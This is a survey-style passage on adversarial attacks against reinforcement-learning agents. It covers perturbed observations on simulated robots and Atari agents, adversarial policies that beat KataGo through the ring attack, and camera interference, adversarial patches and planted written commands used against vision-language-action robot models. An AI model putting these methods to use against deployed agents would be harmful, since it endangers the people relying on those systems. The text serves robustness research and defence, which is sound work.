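How much reward an agent loses to misleading observations depends on whether it can recover. Suppose an attack causes a wrong action with a probability of 0.001 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps. A classifier with the same error rate would get one of 1,000 separate images wrong on average. If an agent loses the reward of five steps before it recovers from a wrong action, its expected loss is about five steps of reward. If the first wrong action makes a robot fall and it can't get up, the expected loss is about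 368 steps of reward.

This build-up is why the constant in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound on lost return is so large. With γ at 0.99, rewards count for roughly 100 steps, so the attacker has about 100 chances to cause an error, and each error can reduce about 100 later rewards. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that the constant should be 2 R_max / (1 − γ)², about 1 per cent higher than the 2020 figure at this γ.

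### An adversary trained on whole episodes

The attacks described so far choose each false observation without planning the next. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can plan ahead because it learns to minimise the agent's total return. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained such an adversary, a second network that receives the true sensor readings and outputs a change to each one. The software limits each change to the allowed size.

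They tested this adversary on robots trained with PPO, a common training algorithm, and no defence. The budget was 0.15 per scaled reading for the Ant and HalfCheetah, 0.075 for the Hopper and 0.05 for the Walker2d. The "imitation" attack runs MAD on a copy of the agent trained on 100 recorded episodes. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
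|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 7,117 | 3,167 | 4,472 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 5,486 | 2,101 | 3,007 |
| Critic | 4,934 | 5,761 | 1,464 | 3,424 |
| Imitation | 3,668 | 1,637 | 2,234 | 2,786 |
| MAD | 1,759 | 1,836 | 1,410 | 2,869 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 489 | 794 | 1,336 |
| Trained adversary | −872 | −660 | 636 | 1,086 |

Random noise left the Ant with 93 per cent of its return and the HalfCheetah with 77 per cent, so a test with noise would have made both look fairly safe. The critic attack was hardly stronger than noise on the Ant, and weaker than noise on the HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Robust Sarsa used the same basic idea and did far more damage, which suggests that the ordinary critic was a poor guide. On the HalfCheetah and Walker2d, attacking a copy of the agent's network worked at least as well as attacking the network itself.

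The negative returns mean that the robots ran backwards. They earn most of their reward for moving forwards, so a robot that stops earns close to nothing, and Robust Sarsa reduced returns to about that level. To push the return below zero, an attack has to make the robot carry out a coordinated series of movements in the other direction. An attack that picks the worst action at each moment is unlikely to produce such a series. If the critic values each action as though the robot will run normally from the next step, it scores the start of a backward stride like a brief delay. The trained adversary minimises the return over the whole episode, so it can learn which sequence of false readings makes the agent's own network keep moving the robot backwards.

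The Hopper and Walker2d kept positive returns, probably because their episodes end when they fall, which leaves little time to collect negative rewards.

Training the adversary doesn't require the network's weights, but it does require running the agent many times while controlling its observations, which in practice means having a copy of the agent and a simulator. Zhang and colleagues also gave this attack more attempts than the others, training 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings for each agent and reporting the lowest return. For Robust Sarsa, they tried 30 settings. Picking the lowest of many averages exaggerates the damage slightly, but not enough to explain the result for the Ant. The Ant's returns had a standard deviation of 436, so chance would typically shift a 50-episode average by only about 62.

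### Steering the agent towards the worst behaviour

Training an adversary gets harder as observations get larger, because the adversary has to choose a change for every reading or pixel. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) splits the task into two stages. The attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" to earn as little reward as possible by acting directly in the environment. Then, at each step of the attack, the attacker searches for the false observation that brings the agent's action probabilities closest to those of the deceptive policy. The attacker needs the agent's gradients and an environment to train in.

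A small gridworld shows why it helps an attacker to have a target. The agent can end in a cell worth +1 or in one worth −1, and the routes to both pass through the same cell, where it has to move right. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action prevents that move, and so keeps the agent from reaching the −1. The attacker does better to let the agent move right and interfere later. Choosing when to attack is not always enough, because where the routes separate, the attacker also has to choose which wrong action the agent takes.

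Qiaoben and colleagues compared the attacks on DQN agents in four Atari games. They limited the Euclidean length of each change to that of shifting every pixel by 0.004 in *Pong*, 0.007 in *Q\*bert*, 0.012 in *Space Invaders* and 0.014 in *BeamRider*. In the table, all attacks except random noise use ten gradient steps per screen, and the attack in the third row uses Huang and colleagues' objective.

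| Attack | Pong | Q\*bert | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 9,402 | 509 | 2,252 |
| Random noise | 19.9 | 7,380 | 217 | 976 |
| Away from preferred action | −21.0 | 210 | 172 | 211 |
| Critic | −19.7 | 158 | 96 | 150 |
| Two-stage | −21.0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

Even the simplest attack makes the agent lose every point in *Pong*, so that game can't be used to compare the attacks. In the other games, the two-stage attack removed nearly all of the score that the other attacks had left. But in *Space Invaders* and *BeamRider*, random noise alone reduced the agent's score by more than half, so these budgets were large for that agent. Each figure is an average of only five games.

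Imitating the deceptive policy more closely at each step doesn't always lower the agent's score. In *Q\*bert*, an agent trained with A2C, a relative of A3C, scored 47 when the attack used one gradient step and 301 when it used ten.

On the robots, the two-stage attack reduced the Hopper's return to 112 and the Walker2d's to −30, while the trained adversary reduced them to 637 and 880 in the same tests. The trained adversary was stronger on the HalfCheetah, with a return of −658 against −315 for the two-stage attack. On the Ant, Qiaoben and colleagues report −841 for their attack and −493 for the trained adversary. But they reused agents released by Zhang and colleagues, who had already reached −872 on the Ant with a trained adversary. The ranking on the Ant may therefore only reflect how well each team tuned the trained adversary.

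The deceptive policy has a flaw of its own. It learns by acting freely, so it may call for actions that no allowed false observation can produce. A later attack, PA-AD, avoids this by training an adversary to choose the agent's next action. A gradient step then looks for an observation that produces the action:

ŝ = the allowed observation with the smallest ‖π(ŝ) − â‖²

where â is the chosen action. Because the adversary's reward depends on what the agent really does, it learns which actions it can bring about. It also has much less to choose, with one number for each of the Ant's eight motors instead of 111 readings. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested each agent against 2,328 trained adversaries and found that the settings that worked best against one agent were often ineffective against another.

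An attacker may also want a specific outcome that the reward does not measure. Lin and colleagues tried to lure Atari agents into chosen states. They trained a model to predict future screens, sampled 2,000 sequences of actions, kept the 400 that ended closest to the target, and sampled again around those. After several rounds, they used a false observation to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, then planned again from the new state. For targets less than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in *Seaquest* and *Chopper Command*, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted poorly. Random actions had reached all the target states, so a rare disaster would probably be harder to bring about.

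*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi agent. An ordinary attack can stop the agent from completing trips, but an attacker may instead want it to pick up passengers and never deliver them. The paper's method calculates the exact probability of such an event with and without an attack, and finds the one observation feature that changes this probability most when altered. In an example with five states, a false observation in one state raised the probability of reaching a forbidden state from 0 to 1. The calculation requires a complete model of the environment, which limits it to problems far smaller than Atari games.

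### Attacks since 2025

Undefended agents trained with newer algorithms are no safer. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tested agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which earned more reward without an attack than Zhang and colleagues' agents had. Under the strongest attack, the HalfCheetah agent's reward fell from 10,985 to −51, and the Ant agent's from 6,583 to −1,953. Under MAD alone, the Ant agent's reward fell to −27, but the HalfCheetah agent still earned 3,288. These results count against the idea that stronger agents are more robust as a general rule. Lin and colleagues had suggested that they might be, because A3C agents resisted their attacks better than DQN agents in most games.

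Attackers without access to the network have become more efficient. *SEBA* (2025) describes a black-box attack on agents that see images, including Atari agents trained with Rainbow, a successor to DQN. The attack reduced the score from 34 to 10 in *Freeway* and from 8,858 to 982 in *Alien*. Training it took 80,000 steps in the environment and 400,000 queries to the agent, compared with 2 million of each for PA-AD and for Zhang and colleagues' trained adversary. Once trained, the attack doesn't need to query the agent, though the attacker must still alter the images. PA-AD, which uses the agent's gradients, did the most damage overall.

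Other recent attacks are designed to make the false images look more natural. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) produces them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In *Pong*, its attack did more damage than a repeated-gradient attack limited to changes of 1/255 per pixel, and in a driving simulator it did more damage than MAD. The attacks did not have equal limits on how much they could change the image, because the generator can change the image's content. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information from several time steps and reports smaller changes to the image than attacks based on the fast gradient sign method, which left visible noise in *Pong* and *Chopper Command*.

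*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) questions the practice of letting attacks on robots change every sensor reading by up to the same amount. It adapts four existing attacks, including MAD and PA-AD, so that each reading has its own limit, which can change with the robot's state. An attack can then introduce a large error in one joint's speed and almost none in the robot's height.

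## Ordinary states that trained policies misread

The attacks in the last section all altered the agent's input. An attacker who can't do that may still be able to choose the situation the agent faces. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the true state, which the agent still observes accurately. Training covers only a tiny share of the states in a large game, so an opponent can steer play into a legal state where the network's output is little more than a guess.

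### A blocker that never stands up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of the other robot's joints. Both had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

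Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker earned a reward only for winning, and its training used the runner's actions but not the runner's network weights. It never learned to stand. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the contests, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

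The researchers tested whether the blocker's posture caused the falls by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker with fixed values from a typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Runner receives the blocker's position | Blocker's position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner made it perform worse, but when the adversary was hidden, the same runner went from losing most contests to winning nearly all of them. The runner had therefore been falling because of how its network responded to accurate readings of the adversary's joints, not because the adversary was physically in its way.

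An odd posture alone rarely defeats the runner. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of these contests, although such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time in a penalty shoot-out. The victim's internal activity also suggests that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's success. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity of the network's inner units during play against a normal opponent, then measured how likely the activity produced by other opponents was under that model. The adversary produced the least likely activity, but random movement produced activity that was nearly as unlikely. Unfamiliar input may be necessary for the attack, but the adversary also had to find the particular unfamiliar postures that make the runner fall.

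Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. A second adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training may have removed the original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

These runners were far from perfect, so their failures might only reflect limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

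In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

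KataGo's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then tries out promising sequences of moves and applies the network to the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits.

An adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its training used 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. In testing, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

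| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness, but it plays Go poorly. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice, and one of the researchers, a beginner at Go, beat it.

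### How the ring is lost

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move, lost to the adversary:

1. White opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90 per cent.
2. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards this group is dead, meaning that White can't prevent its eventual capture.
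3. Black's stones surround the small group and link up on the far side of it, forming a closed ring.
4. From move 74, White slowly builds a second wall around the outside. The black ring now lies between white stones on both sides.
5. At move 189, White cuts off the last way out. Black can no longer save the ring, and losing so many stones turns a huge lead into a defeat.

Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with simple moves. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them.

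In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, says he believes that networks like KataGo's "learn one wrong algorithm or another" for judging how safe a group is. One candidate is to start at any stone, follow the group in every direction and add up the liberties. This works when every branch comes to an end, but in a large ring the count keeps going round and adds the same liberties repeatedly.

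Suppose Black's ring has three liberties and the white stones it is racing to capture have five. White needs three moves to capture and Black needs five, so Black loses the race. If the network goes around the ring three times, it counts nine liberties instead of three. Black then seems to be well ahead, and there seems to be no reason to spend a move saving the ring.

Wu estimates that the simple count works on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games, and that many of the remaining groups are safe anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method.

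### Why more search helps only partly

Search can correct the network if it follows a sequence all the way to the capture, because the loss is then visible on the board. If it stops earlier, it relies on the network's mistaken estimate. The search also visits mostly moves the network favours, so it may barely examine the move that would save the ring.

Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, it had chosen a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 visits it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

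That adversary had trained only against versions of KataGo with little search. A later one, trained against versions with up to 131,072 visits, set deeper traps. In a sample of 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. If five moves are worth considering at each turn, looking two moves further ahead multiplies the number of sequences by 25. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it did not find a winning move even with 1 billion.

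### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), learned the method from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

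People can learn the ring attack because it is a general idea that works in many positions, whereas an attack on individual pixels depends on thousands of tiny changes that follow no pattern a person could remember. Other players have used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The computer adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, transferred less well. It plays at a novice level, but it still won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both programs that top professionals almost never beat.

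### Misread position or bad strategy

KataGo's input gives the exact place of every stone, but its estimates of its winning chances suggest that it loses the ring because it misjudges the position, not just because it lacks a good plan. If it had judged the position correctly, its estimate should have dropped as White closed in. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. By then, it was usually several moves too late to save the ring, so no plan could have rescued Black and the estimate was wrong about the position itself.

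An earlier attack is a clearer example. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon. Over 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its final move, but it won only 1.2 per cent of them. It predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network estimated the adversary's chances at 98.6 per cent, which was almost exactly right, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions accurately. A fixed rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it learned the ring attack.

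In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how networks read the board. They gave their own Go networks an extra output that predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game. In one example, White was about to capture a black ring, but an ordinary convolutional network predicted that Black would own the ring's points.

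This error still differs from misreading a blurred digit, because the network receives the correct stone positions but misjudges whether the stones will survive. KataGo's strategy also contributes, since it helps to build the ring, but it has little reason to avoid a shape that its network rates as safe.

### Programs trained to resist the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings of stones. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, again by capturing rings.

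In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, after its developers had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a per cent. A new adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. Another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network, even when that network had 65,536 visits.

Another attack, the "gift attack", doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the information was available. The attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo using 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

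As a second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. The final program rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but the last one, trained against that final program, won 42 per cent of games when the program searched with 65,536 visits per move. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the program. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence had made the program harder to beat, at least for a newly trained attacker.

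The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo's convolutional layers mainly pass information between neighbouring points, which could explain why it misreads a large ring. A vision transformer lets every point exchange information with every other point in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind. According to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its strength is just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it still lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted adversary. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer.

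### Too few examples or a wrong rule

These failures may have occurred because training included too few rings of stones. If so, more examples should fix the problem, and a network that has learned from many rings should also judge slightly different ones correctly. Alternatively, the network may have learned a wrong rule for judging groups. In that case, closing a ring with a single stone should sharply change the network's internal activity, programs trained separately on similar games should make the same mistake, and extra examples may only add exceptions to the rule.

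The training results partly fit the first reading. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. New attacks also need more computing power per percentage point of success than attacks on the original program did.

But the improvement doesn't carry over well from one kind of ring to another. The adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds all used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, yet each new one could again defeat a program that had learned to handle the previous ones. Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of rings, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover with examples.

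Activity inside the network also gives some support to the idea that it learned a wrong rule. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25 and then diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on rings changed the same channels. This shows that the network responds to the closed loop, but not that it counts liberties more than once. In another forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Robert Jasiek objected that Wu's explanation was a guess based on the program's behaviour, since nobody had extracted such a rule from the network.

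The results favour the explanation that the network learned a wrong rule, which survived because rings were rare and training corrects errors mainly in states that come up often. The evidence is weakest that there was one specific rule. If the network had learned to count correctly around any loop, the defence should have worked for all rings at once, but the result looks more like a growing set of partial corrections.

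Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that the network's design matters too. They trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both then played the original adversary from 24 positions in which a ring already existed. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of the 720 games and the mixed one lost 24 per cent. Because the training games were identical, the difference can't come from coverage alone. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the defended versions of KataGo had also looked safe until new adversaries were trained against them.

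### Self-play as a possible cause

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side is likely to attack a ring that both evaluate as safe. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network also misread rings, and it learned from human games, which contain few large rings too. Self-play can therefore explain why KataGo's training didn't expose the problem, but the error can occur without it.

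Training against a more varied set of opponents might expose such errors earlier. *GARIP* (2026) describes a form of self-play that keeps the learner close to a running average of its past policies. This made agents harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, where ordinary self-play tends to cycle, but not in Animal Shogi, where ordinary self-play already stabilizes. In Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) found that training against a population of opponents generally produced more robust agents than single-player training, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of these agents more than half the time.

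KataGo now has a transformer network. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that this network misreads complicated fights less often than its predecessor does with the same amount of search. Fewer errors in ordinary games are weak evidence of robustness against adversaries, since KataGo was already superhuman when a novice-level adversary beat it. The relevant test would be to train a new adversary against the transformer network.

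## Robots and agents built on large pretrained models

The Pong, Go and walking agents each learned a single task from scratch, and a network trained only on Pong screens has no basis for interpreting any other image. Many robots now use a network that first learned from a vast number of images and texts, a stage called pretraining, before engineers adapted it to the robot. Tests on simulated and real robot arms have found that such a network often reads camera images less reliably than a person does, even though the pretraining images show dolls, toasters and bottles in many rooms and in good and bad light.

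### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is a policy like the others, except that its observation includes the instruction and, in some models, readings from the robot's joints. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, describe the usual steps:

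1. A visual encoder turns each camera image into lists of numbers that summarise what is in it.
2. A text encoder does the same for an instruction such as "pour the tea into the cup".
3. A language model takes both sets of lists and produces action tokens, which take the place of the words it would normally write.
4. An action decoder converts the tokens into a movement: three numbers for how far the gripper shifts, three for how it turns, and one for whether it opens or closes.

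The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

Models differ mainly in the last step, producing the movement. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, generates the movement one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. It selects each token from a set of discrete values, so a small change in the scores can change which token it selects, just as a small change in Q-values can change a Pong agent's action. A wrong token also influences the ones after it. π0 starts from a random movement and adjusts it step by step towards a suitable one, so its output can vary smoothly.

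Pretraining changes a network's weights but doesn't reduce the number of inputs an attacker can alter. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers per image. For a single linear unit with that many inputs, the worst-case change moves the output 388 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, compared with 168 times for the Pong input. Any gain in safety from pretraining must therefore come from the learned weights, and only a test can show whether there is one.

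### A general model in the control loop

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 96 papers on the security of robots built on large pretrained models. It separates planning, which breaks a task into steps, from the policy, which turns each step into an action. A vision-language-action model does both. General models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, which were not built for robots, usually only plan, but they can also control a robot arm directly.

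A large pretrained model can control a robot through a program that sends it the instruction, the latest camera frames and a list of permitted commands. The model replies with a command, and the program carries it out and sends new frames. In Alt (2026), *SayDo*, a test with a simulated arm, the commands include picking up, placing and pouring, and the model sees the frames from its last three turns. It continues until it stops on its own or reaches a limit of 15 to 40 commands. The models in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) control a real robot at a lower level, by specifying the gripper's position or the joint angles.

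A Pong network outputs a value for every action even if its input is pure static. When the image is poor, a general model can, instead of guessing, write that it can't tell what is in front of the arm, send the operator a question (Alt's list has a command for speaking), or issue no further commands.

### Interference with the camera

Lu and colleagues studied attackers who know nothing about the model and can't touch the data between camera and network. These attackers disturb the camera with light, sound or radio waves. The image may be washed out, blurred, cut off partway, crossed by coloured stripes or overlaid with a projected picture. All of these changes far exceed a norm bound of 1/255 per pixel, and most would be obvious to anyone looking at the image.

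The researchers first simulated the effects at three strengths and tested four models on Libero, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Libero has four groups of tasks. In "Spatial" the same objects appear in different arrangements, in "Object" the robot must pick out different objects, in "Goal" the scene stays the same but the instruction changes, and in "Long" the tasks have several stages. The researchers then disturbed the cameras of a real arm as it picked up and placed a block.

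Each entry below gives the success rate in simulation under the strongest interference, averaged over the four groups, then the number of successes in ten attempts with the real arm.

| Camera image | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Stripes from radio interference | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Projected picture | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
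| Stripes from a laser | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
| Cut off partway | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
| Blurred | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
| Washed out by a laser | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a newer version of OpenVLA with the same pretraining but a different method of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a robot. Even the weakest blur in the simulator cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 77 to 5 per cent, but it cut OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97 to 96. Lu and colleagues attribute OpenVLA-OFT's resistance to blur to its use of several cameras and the robot's joint readings. The models' shared pretraining therefore can't explain the difference. An additional source of information seems to matter more, as memory did for the Hopper.

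Only OpenVLA, which did badly both in simulation and on the real arm, had closely matching results, although Lu and colleagues write that the real and simulated results agree closely. The other three models kept an average success rate of 72 to 75 per cent under the strongest simulated interference, but succeeded in only 12 of 180 attempts on the real arm. Each entry covers only ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 84 per cent would almost never fail all ten.

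Several differences could explain why good scores under simulated interference were a poor guide to performance on the real arm. For the projected picture and the laser glare, the simulation added a recorded pattern to a finished image, whereas a real camera may also respond to the extra light, for example by darkening the rest of the picture. The real attacks used settings found by a search in the simulator, which may not match the strongest level in the table. The models had also learned the block task from only one hour of recordings of a person steering the arm, so they may have been less secure to begin with.

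When the real arm failed, it opened its gripper and dropped the object, hit something, picked up the wrong object, or moved erratically. A success rate counts all of these as the same failure, whereas the Ant's return reflected how badly the robot did, falling below zero when it ran backwards. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could steer a model towards the most harmful of these failures.

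### Success without reading the scene

Another experiment casts doubt on the high scores in the simulator. Lu and colleagues also interfered with the microphone that receives the robot's instructions, and simulated the result by replacing the instruction with the word "None". OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98 per cent of the Object tasks and 81 per cent of the Long tasks, but only 10 per cent of the Goal tasks, which use the same scene for several goals.

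In the Object and Long groups, each scene goes with one instruction, so a model that recognises the scene can infer what to do. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast, too, may have memorised which actions go with which surroundings, which would explain why they keep working when the image is damaged. A model that needs only a rough impression of the scene loses little if stripes cover part of it. Similarly, the *Freeway* agent was safe from false screens because it could play one fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen. A model that relies on memorised scenes may do much worse in an unfamiliar kitchen, for which it has no memorised actions.

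The drop in the Long tasks also has more than one cause. Under the strongest blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 91 per cent of the Spatial tasks but only 10 per cent of the Long ones. Errors that build up over a longer episode are probably only part of the explanation, because two Spatial tasks in a row should succeed about 82 per cent of the time. Some Long tasks also require the robot to find particular objects, such as a can of soup and a box of cream cheese, and success in the Object tasks fell to 9 per cent. Blur seems to have removed the details that distinguish one object from another.

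### Noise and printed patches

Yan and colleagues tested a fine-tuned OpenVLA on the same groups of simulated tasks, changing the image, the instruction or both. The table gives failure rates for some of the image changes. For comparison, the top row gives the failure rate with undisturbed images for an OpenVLA that Lu and colleagues tuned separately.

| Change to the image | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
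|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 12% | 21% | 46% |
| Normally distributed noise | 21% | 87% | 19% | 67% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 76% | 97% | 83% | 83% |
| Patch resembling an object in the scene | 64% | 67% | 78% | 95% |
| Patch on the robot's arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both kinds of noise are random and require no knowledge of the model to produce. Normally distributed noise made little difference in the Spatial and Goal tasks but made most of the Object tasks fail. The 48 per cent average over the four groups does not reflect this difference. Each task ran only five times, and the limit of 200 steps per run may itself account for some failures in the Long tasks.

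The noise had a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels out of 255, which is easy to see, although Yan and colleagues describe the changes as minor. People can still recognise a carton of orange juice through it. These results show that random noise can be enough to make a pretrained model fail, without any search for the worst direction. They don't show that OpenVLA is more sensitive than a Pong agent, because the random noise that barely affected the Pong agent's play was much weaker.

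With full access to the network, the researchers computed each patch's pattern to push the model's movement as far as possible from the correct one, measured by squared distance. This applies the idea of the maximal action difference attack to a small region of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel there may change. The patch on the arm made the robot fail every time, possibly because the arm is in view throughout a task.

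Printed patterns also work on real robots. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a printed patch cut a robot arm's average success rate over three tasks from 72 to 23 per cent. The arm succeeded 14 per cent of the time at stacking, the task that required the most precision. The test is more convincing than most because each task ran 100 times, with varied camera angles, camera distances and starting positions for the objects. An attack on individual pixels would probably fail under such changes, because the pattern would no longer line up with the pixels it was designed for.

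Another of Yan and colleagues' attacks, almost as reliable as the patch on the arm, changed the image and the instruction together. The model compares each part of the image with each word, and a high similarity between the word "bowl" and one region helps it find the bowl. The attack looks for the pair of changes that alters these similarities most:

L = average over all i and j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ′) |

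Here pᵢ is the list of numbers for part i of the image, wⱼ is the list for word j, and the dashes mark the altered versions. The model failed in at least 90 per cent of the episodes in every group. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the link between words and image is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. The experiment supports only the claim that it is sufficient, since it doesn't rule out failures in which the link stays intact.

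Changes to the wording of an instruction are also weaker evidence of misreading. In one example, the researchers replaced "the black bowl" with "the one", and the robot picked up the wrong object, but a person might have made the same mistake. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz misled drones and a small robotic car by placing written commands in the camera's view. This is a different kind of attack, because the model reads the words correctly and then obeys them.

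### Models that predict what comes next

A newer type, the world-action model, also predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts. To make good predictions, it has to represent where objects are and how they move, which might protect it against meaningless changes in the pixels.

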